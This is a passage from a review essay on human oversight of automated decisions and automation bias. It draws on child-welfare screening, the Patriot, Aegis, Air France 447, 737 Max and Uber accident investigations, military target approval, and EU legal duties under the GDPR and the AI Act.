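Racial disparities did not grow after the county introduced the tool. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, rates rose for both groups and did not vary noticeably with neighbourhood poverty. These results differ from Kentucky's, perhaps because one agency handled all the calls under the same supervision, whereas Kentucky's judges were elected and worked in separate counties.

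The workers had also learned to assess reports before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after August 2016 would do as well, much as Bainbridge worried about later generations of plant operators. A newcomer who has always seen a score first may never acquire the skill, and an experienced worker may lose it through disuse, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Human oversight may therefore be strongest in the first 17 months of a new system, when nearly everyone still remembers the old way of working.

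## Accident investigations and system safety research

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score because they had other information and time to use it. A US Army missile crew in Kuwait in 2003 had about a minute, and its one independent check failed. Investigators may spend months or years on an accident like that. Their reports often give much more detail than court or agency records about what the machine displayed, what its operator knew and what the employer had arranged.

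### Why an inquiry should not stop at the operator

System safety is the engineering field that treats accidents as failures of a whole system of people, machines and organisations. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, drew seven lessons from the field in a 2012 book. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies them to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe recommends for AI |
|---|---|
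| Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system | Look for hazards in the whole system, including how people use it |
| A chain of events cannot fully explain an accident | Set limits on what the system may do, and decide who enforces them |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Work out what each person or program must know and be able to do |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Keep designers, operators and affected people in agreement about how the system behaves |
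| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software and its suppliers in the search for hazards |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Audit them, investigate incidents and let staff report problems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can admit mistakes |

The fourth lesson is the most relevant to reliance. Dobbe points out that workers routinely adapt official procedures because time is short or because they know the job better than the designer does. So after an accident, investigators can often find a rule the operator broke, but many operators who had no accident will have broken it too.

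*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, explains why many inquiries stop at the operator. Investigators who trace a chain of events backwards find it hard to identify an event that led a person to make a particular decision. Investigators using Leveson's method instead ask why the decision made sense to that person at the time, then ask the same about the managers and designers whose choices shaped it.

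In Leveson's model, a person or machine that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a working picture of how the process behaves. For a doctor who reviews heart tracings, the goal is to treat only patients who have atrial fibrillation, the action is overriding the machine, and the observation comes from the tracing. The doctor's working picture has to include the machine as well as the heart, such as the machine's tendency to misread patients with a tremor. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when this picture does not match reality. A hospital that updates the software without telling its doctors what has changed could therefore cause them to over-rely on it, even if they are as careful as before.

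### The Patriot crew's one minute

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards the Patriot crew. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

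The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider airspace. Unlike the hotline workers, they had almost nothing to check the machine's classification against.

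The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on identifying false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its airfield. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

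McCarthy works upwards from the battery to find who else could have prevented the launch. Battalion headquarters could have sent narrower criteria by radio, and it had allowed the battery to operate with only one means of identifying friendly aircraft. The air wing had tested only one IFF mode before take-off, and nobody reported during the mission that the Tornado was not replying. The analysis relies on published findings and adds little new evidence, but it shows how many people besides the crew had a chance to prevent the accident.

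A safeguard that commanders introduced after this loss contributed to the next one. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance, describes the events in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

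The officer either did not know that the order amounted to permission to fire or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers a reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. Within weeks, the military had moved from what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse of automation to what they call disuse.

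### Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights

Accident investigators rarely know how often a similar accident could have happened but didn't. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, provides some of this data for Patriot. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending.

Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the second rate, and someone who had seen the system correctly ignore thousands of friendly aircraft could easily underestimate it. Because there were only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%.

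The Board calculated that friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one, which creates the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described. It concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when crews met situations they had not practised.

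### Aegis and the rejected identification

The US Navy's Aegis system has similar capabilities to the Army's Patriot, including firing without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy warned in a 1991 training manual that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction.

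Yet in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. The Patriot crew had made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong classification.

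Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach removes the risk of disaster. That seems right, but comparing two systems that faced different threats in different wars does not establish which approach is safer. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Its advice is to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, so following it might not have saved the Tornado.

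### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to take over. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the next four and a half minutes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

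| Time since autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Displayed speeds begin to fall sharply | One copilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | Aircraft starts to climb | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon urges a descent |
| 0:46 | Continuous stall warning begins | The copilot flying increases thrust and raises the nose again |
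| 1:37 | Speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
| About 2:15 | Speed readings recover and the stall warning starts again | The copilot flying has begun to lower the nose |
| 4:23 | Recordings end | |

All 228 people on board died. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The copilot who was flying mostly did the opposite, even while the stall warning was sounding and after all three speed displays were working again, about a minute into the emergency.

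But the warning also became misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall, because the speed readings had become invalid, and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. Anyone guided by the warning alone might have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. Kahn and colleagues add that a flurry of other alerts made it extremely hard to recognise what was happening.

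All three Air France pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. BEA found that they did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, which suggests that one exercise was not enough to teach them to recognise the situation under pressure. Airbus's computers normally prevent stalls, so pilots rarely experience one in service. The blocked probes disabled that protection along with the autopilot, forcing the kind of sudden takeover that Bainbridge had warned about.

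The BEA's summary presents the accident as a chain of events, mostly things the crew did or failed to do. Its 41 recommendations are much broader, covering training, simulators, cockpit design, the use of feedback from earlier flights and government oversight of airlines. Replacing the copilot would have left most of those problems in place.

### Final authority at Airbus and Boeing

Flight 447 also raised doubts about Airbus's approach to automation. In normal operation, an Airbus has hard limits that prevent pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe bounds. A Boeing has soft limits, which warn pilots but let them go further. Hard limits protect passengers from a pilot's mistake, though some critics argued after the accident that these limits had made pilots too dependent on automation. Soft limits let pilots overrule the computer when it is faulty, but also when it is correct and they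 are mistaken.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) explain in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 Max. Moving the engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that made it fly like an older 737, which avoided the cost of extensive pilot retraining. When a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

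Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not properly explained the change to them. Kahn and colleagues report that US investigators found pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed when it assessed the danger. Boeing had relied on the pilots as a safeguard without making sure they could act as one.

Both the Airbus and the Boeing accidents began with a faulty sensor reading. On Flight 447, the automation returned control to pilots who did not understand the situation. On the 737 Max, it kept acting on the false reading while the pilots struggled against it. Who had formal authority seems to have mattered less than whether the pilots knew what the automation was doing and why. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly. Both companies' aircraft have strong safety records, so a few crashes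 cannot show that one philosophy is better.

### The Tempe test driver

A person supervising a self-driving car may have to respond within seconds. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Uber employed a test driver to take over in risky conditions, but the driver had been looking at a phone. Most early news coverage focused on the driver's inattention.

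According to Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also identified the driver's role as the probable cause. It then listed how Uber had contributed, including through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against "automation complacency". It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture.

A driver who had been watching the road might have prevented the death. But Uber had given the driver a kind of monitoring job that people are known to do badly, then failed to check whether the driver was doing it. Dismissing the driver would have left the next one with the same job. Stricter rules alone might not have helped much either, and Dobbe cites research suggesting that they can make safety worse.

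Dobbe instead recommends three of Leveson's design principles. Designers should provide more than one way to reach safety, let operators make corrections in small steps, and make mistakes visible while there is still time to undo them. In a test car, an independent braking system could be a second way to stop. If a camera detected the driver looking at a phone, the car could stop before any hazard appeared. Correcting in small steps is harder, because a pedestrian in the road may leave time for only one action.

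These measures would also have to do more than keep the driver's eyes on the road, as the crashes in Volvo's test-track study showed.

### Tesla's recall as an unfinished test

Tesla has tried to correct a similar problem among ordinary drivers. Its Autopilot system can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky.

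The NTSB found that the system had not been designed to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, and that Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Kahn and colleagues report that, shortly before the crash, even Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, had missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails or calls during a test of Autopilot.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes that reportedly involved Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles to strengthen the controls on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. A software update sent over the internet made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer for drivers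 who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

The update required no training, and drivers could ignore the written summary and some of the new safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation into Autosteer and the update. That November, Kahn and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how well the changes worked.

Crashes per mile with Autosteer could fall after the update even if drivers supervised it no better than before. Drivers annoyed by the new alerts might stop using Autosteer on busy roads and keep it for empty motorways, where crashes are less likely. A fair test of whether drivers had become more attentive would compare similar drivers on similar roads, and would count how often they corrected the car as well as how often they crashed.

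### The errors people caught and the benefit of hindsight

Accident reports almost never count the machine errors that operators caught, and nobody can calculate *h*, the share of a machine's errors that people catch, from the failures alone. If a Patriot crew correctly refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft, there may be nothing to investigate. The Defense Science Board could count the flights and the wrong engagements, but its published summary does not include the number of other errors that operators caught.

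This also makes causes hard to establish. Suppose 1,000 crews each receive a false warning, five of them shoot down a friendly aircraft, and investigators find that all five had been trained to trust the system. If the other 995 had received the same training, it cannot explain why only five fired. If only 200 of the others had received it, the training is a likely cause. BEA's investigation included a useful comparison of this kind, which looked at other flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising.

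Hindsight causes a different problem, because waiting looks like the obvious choice once investigators know that the object on the screen was a Tornado. But the crew believed that a missile was coming towards them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. To judge the decision fairly, investigators would have to ask how often crews who saw the same display and received no IFF reply would have been right to fire.

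Warnings also look clearer after a disaster. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automated air defence, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later said that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises before the war. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that organisations often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. Applied to the Army, that is a serious charge. But organisations also receive warnings about disasters that never happen, so studying only disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

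A related weakness of system safety is that investigators who look for faults in training, procedures and management will probably find some in any large organisation, even one that has had no accident. The Tornado inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors without saying how much each one mattered, so its list would be little help to a commander with money to fix only two of them.

Accident reports are much better at showing how a failure can happen. Few planners would have guessed that an order to prepare launchers could cause one to fire, and a single case is enough to justify changing the procedure. Reports of near misses could supply some of the successes that accident reports leave out, but Dobbe notes that people may withhold them if they fear that others will use the information against them. Investigators therefore have a practical reason as well as a moral one to avoid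 blaming people, whoever is legally liable.

### Human approval of military targets

People now cite the same evidence in arguments about whether a person should approve each target that an AI system proposes. Mikey Dickerson, founder of the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, argued in the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in March 2026 that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". In his view, such people lose concentration and then the skill they need to supervise.

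Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often halted with unhelpful error messages, and operators could press a key to continue. Some did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so by the time a real malfunction occurred, they were used to continuing. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

Dickerson goes further and calls the illusion of oversight worse than no oversight. That can be true if a weak check persuades commanders to use a less accurate system. Suppose they would accept a system without human approval only if no more than 5% of its targets were wrong, but would accept a 10% error rate if an officer approved each target. If the officer catches a fifth of the wrong targets and never rejects a right one, about 8% of the approved targets are still wrong. But if commanders would have used the same system without the officer,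 the check prevents some mistaken strikes.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two serving officers and a defence researcher, are more hopeful about human supervision. They want armed forces to train operators in the limits of both the AI and their own judgment, monitor the operators' performance as well as the machine's, and introduce new systems gradually. Military aviation already takes this approach, continually training and evaluating aircrew. These proposals partly answer Dickerson's objection, since they would give the operator a more demanding role than pressing a button. But Hawley, after more than 35 years of work on air defence, doubts that training can make people reliable supervisors of a complex automated system.

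Hawley nevertheless supports extensive automation when many missiles arrive at once, because people who try to check each one may be overwhelmed. This is a pressing concern in current wars. According to FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran.

How much a crew should trust the system also depends on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. Suppose the system detects 99% of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, about 29% of its alarms are false. If there are ten, about 0.1% are. The crew should look for more evidence in the first case and fire quickly in the second.

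The argument for speed is weaker when armed forces choose targets on the ground. Unlike a crew under missile attack, a commander planning a strike on a building can often choose how long to allow for the decision. The commander could then give the officer who approves the strike enough time and independent information to find a reason to refuse.

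## Legal research on duties of human oversight

Many laws require a person to check a machine's decisions or approve them before they take effect. Few of these laws specify how much time that person should have or what share of the machine's errors they should catch. Legal scholars have examined whether people can do what these laws require, and who takes the blame when they can't.

### What governments ask of the human

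*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern controversial American risk scores, including the one used by Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Green found the documents by searching legislation, news and academic work, so the collection covers prominent policies but is not a representative sample.

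Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and most of these also let people ask for human review afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, as a Washington State law does for government decisions that involve facial recognition.

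Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. In most high-stakes government systems, an official already makes the final decision, so a rule against decisions made solely by machine does not affect them. Where the rule does apply, an agency can avoid it by having someone click "approve". A right to later review helps only those who know about it and can manage without the benefit or the job while they wait.

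Discretion does little good if officials use it badly. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but Green finds they generally expect that reviewers will have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, will understand how it works and will weigh all the relevant information. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have that authority. Explanations of the algorithm seldom helped people catch its errors in the experiments described earlier. Weighing all the information may be the hardest expectation to meet, because a score can change what seems important. In experiments that Green cites, judges,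 law students and laypeople gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

### How oversight can make a poor tool acceptable

Green also objects that the promise of human oversight leads governments to use tools they should reject. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

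Green points out that this reasoning undermines the case for using the score. A score that may only accompany a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway serves no purpose. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, so the court needs to know whether it is good enough to do that.

The same problem is sharper in a Detroit case, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, but had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

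Suppose such a system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 40 are right. Officers reject 90% of the wrong matches and 10% of the right ones, which would be impressive by the standards of most experiments on reliance. They keep 36 right matches and 96 wrong ones, so about 73% of the remaining suspects are innocent. The city should compare this result with not using the system at all, because nobody was proposing to arrest people based on the machine's matches alone, even though the officers' review greatly improves on them. A match might still be useful as a lead that detectives have to confirm with other evidence, but it would be indefensible as grounds for arrest.

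### How far Green's evidence carries

Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. The evidence in earlier sections supports the weaker conclusion that a legislature should not assume people can. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many wrong scores. After Green's paper, the Dane County trial found that a commissioner's own bail decisions were at least as good as a formula's, and Angelova and colleagues found that one judge in ten beat an algorithm when overriding it.

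Green calls some overrides harmful, but that judgment also depends on what the decision is meant to achieve. When judges in Virginia declined to jail young defendants with high scores, they may have been applying a sentencing principle that the score did not reflect. Racially unequal overrides are much harder to defend and are the strongest part of Green's case against relying on discretion.

The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools rests mainly on how officials defend those tools. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. This shows that officials find human oversight a convenient defence. To show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt worse tools, researchers would need to compare similar governments with and without such rules. Green accepts that better design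 might improve oversight, and would require agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain why lawmakers keep requiring a person in the loop. A lawmaker worries that an algorithm is inflexible or biased, notices that people can be flexible and fair, and mistakenly expects the person's strengths simply to cancel the machine's weaknesses. *Humans in the Loop* calls this the MABA-MABA trap, from "men are better at, machines are better at", the style of comparison that Fitts's list made famous.

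Combining a human reviewer with an algorithm can instead produce the faults of both. The reviewer may slow the system down and apply its rules inconsistently, while the system's pace leaves the reviewer too little time to consider each person's circumstances.

Lawmakers can also fall into the trap because they have not decided what role the person should play. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, which the examples below illustrate with a hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office.

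| Role | Purpose | What the caseworker might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with unusual circumstances | Notice that the program has counted a one-off payment as salary |
| **Resilience** | Keep things safe when the system fails | Process urgent claims by hand during a breakdown |
| **Justificatory** | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Write an explanation of a refusal |
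| **Dignitary** | Respect the person affected | Meet the claimant and listen |
| **Accountability** | Give someone responsibility for the result | Sign the decision |
| **Stand-in** | Represent human values or show that someone acted | Attend a review panel so that it includes a person |
| **Friction** | Slow the process down | Wait a day before stopping a payment |
| **Warm body** | Preserve a human job | Stay in post after the office automates the work |
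| **Interface** | Help people deal with the system | Guide a claimant through the online form |

A caseworker could perform one of these roles well and another badly. Someone who spends an hour with each claimant may treat them with great respect but miss an error in the program's arithmetic. Someone who must sign 200 decisions a day can be blamed for mistakes but probably corrects very few. If a law requires "human oversight" without specifying which role, an agency may choose the cheapest and require only a signature.

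The roles also need different tests. Counting corrected errors makes sense for a corrective role, but it is a poor way to judge whether a claimant received a fair hearing. Tests of whether people correct bias may give discouraging results. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals were about as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people should be in the loop, partly because they disagree among themselves. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good and doubts that doctors will often improve it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. They agree that lawmakers who require a person in the loop should regulate the whole system around that person, including the technology, the staff and the organisation. They point to the rules for railways, nuclear reactors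 and medical devices as models.

For the benefits office, such rules might limit the number of claims per caseworker, require the software to show the original documents, and protect staff who override it in good faith. System safety engineers recommend similar measures after accidents. But a suitable limit for benefit claims would not suit chest X-rays, so people who know the particular work have to write much of this regulation. A single law covering every sector can't easily include such specific rules, and Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

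### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The final AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their own work. A company that sells diagnostic software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the provider's main duties.

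Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight must be stronger when the system is riskier or more autonomous. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

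The article then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The research described earlier suggests a difficulty with each requirement.

| What overseers must be able to do | Why this may be difficult |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | An accurate system gives people few errors to learn from |
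| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations often make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Overruling it may expose them to blame |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some tasks, such as flying, cannot simply stop |

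Most of these duties concern what overseers can do, and none specifies how well they must do it. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and doctors using the system might still accept half of its errors. Whether that would break the law depends on how courts interpret the requirement that oversight be effective.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of wrong matches get past both, and about 10% of right matches are lost. But if the same resemblance fools both reviewers, the second adds little. A false match can deprive someone of their liberty in policing, migration,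 border control and asylum, but national or EU law can waive the rule in these areas where it considers two reviewers disproportionate.

### What Article 26 asks of the organisation

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital or agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the AI Act defines it, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

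Deployers must make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If Allegheny County's hotline had been in Europe, this duty might have covered the database fault that removed parts of families' histories. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system covered by Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, makes or helps make decisions about them. Without that notice, few people would know there was anything to challenge.

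Article 26 comes closer than Article 14 to addressing the conditions that determine whether oversight works. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time for each case and access to information that the machine did not use. But the article does not explicitly require either, and it leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources. An employer could therefore train a caseworker thoroughly and then assign more cases than anyone could check.

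Neither article is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, credit scoring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

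Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid both articles indefinitely. The same regulation weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

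### Can a law make people aware of their own bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not find out from the Act's drafting history why lawmakers named automation bias but not others, such as algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where it is affected by tiredness, workload, training and accountability, none of which the provider controls. They would interpret Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty. That seems sensible, though a court might decide that lawmakers would have mentioned the bias in Article 26 if they had meant deployers to have that duty.

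Enforcement would be difficult even if both had the duty. A doctor who accepts a machine's wrong diagnosis may have been careless or may have made the same mistake independently, and a single case cannot show which. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or look for suspiciously fast approvals. A log that shows a caseworker approving 40 complex claims in ten minutes would be strong evidence that the caseworker did not read them, but most logs will be more ambiguous.

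Sometimes the parties will disagree about whether the machine was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, an AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider's standard requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. A court would have to decide what fair selection required before anyone could show that the overseer had relied too much on the AI.

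Naming only one bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider worried about Article 14 might add so many warnings to its software that doctors reject good advice along with bad. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in control. That choice is defensible if it benefits the person affected, but a patient gains nothing from a doctor's independence when the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis.

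They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research on how people use AI, covering all the relevant biases. Providers and deployers would then have to keep up with the evidence. This is more flexible than writing today's findings into law, but studies often conflict about what works, so a company could probably find one that supports its existing practices.

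The Act exempts certain Annex III systems from these duties if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a tool meant only as support can still influence people who trust it. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

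### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

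The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having a machine produce a score and a person act on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned a woman who had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what her score was based on, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

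The judges held that the score itself was an automated decision because the lender relied on it so strongly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

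A credit score can fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even when a bank clerk has formal power to approve the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that such scoring is prohibited in principle when the scoring agency's clients, such as banks, give it a determining role. The German court had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

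The ruling makes people's actual reliance on a machine legally important, which is a real improvement on asking whether a person was present. But "strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of how carefully someone checks. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time. A perfect reviewer would override it in 2% of cases, but so would a careless one who picked 2% at random. A bank could make its clerks look more independent by telling them to override more scores, but this might make its lending worse.

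The Commission has proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the proposal out of a draft compromise.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

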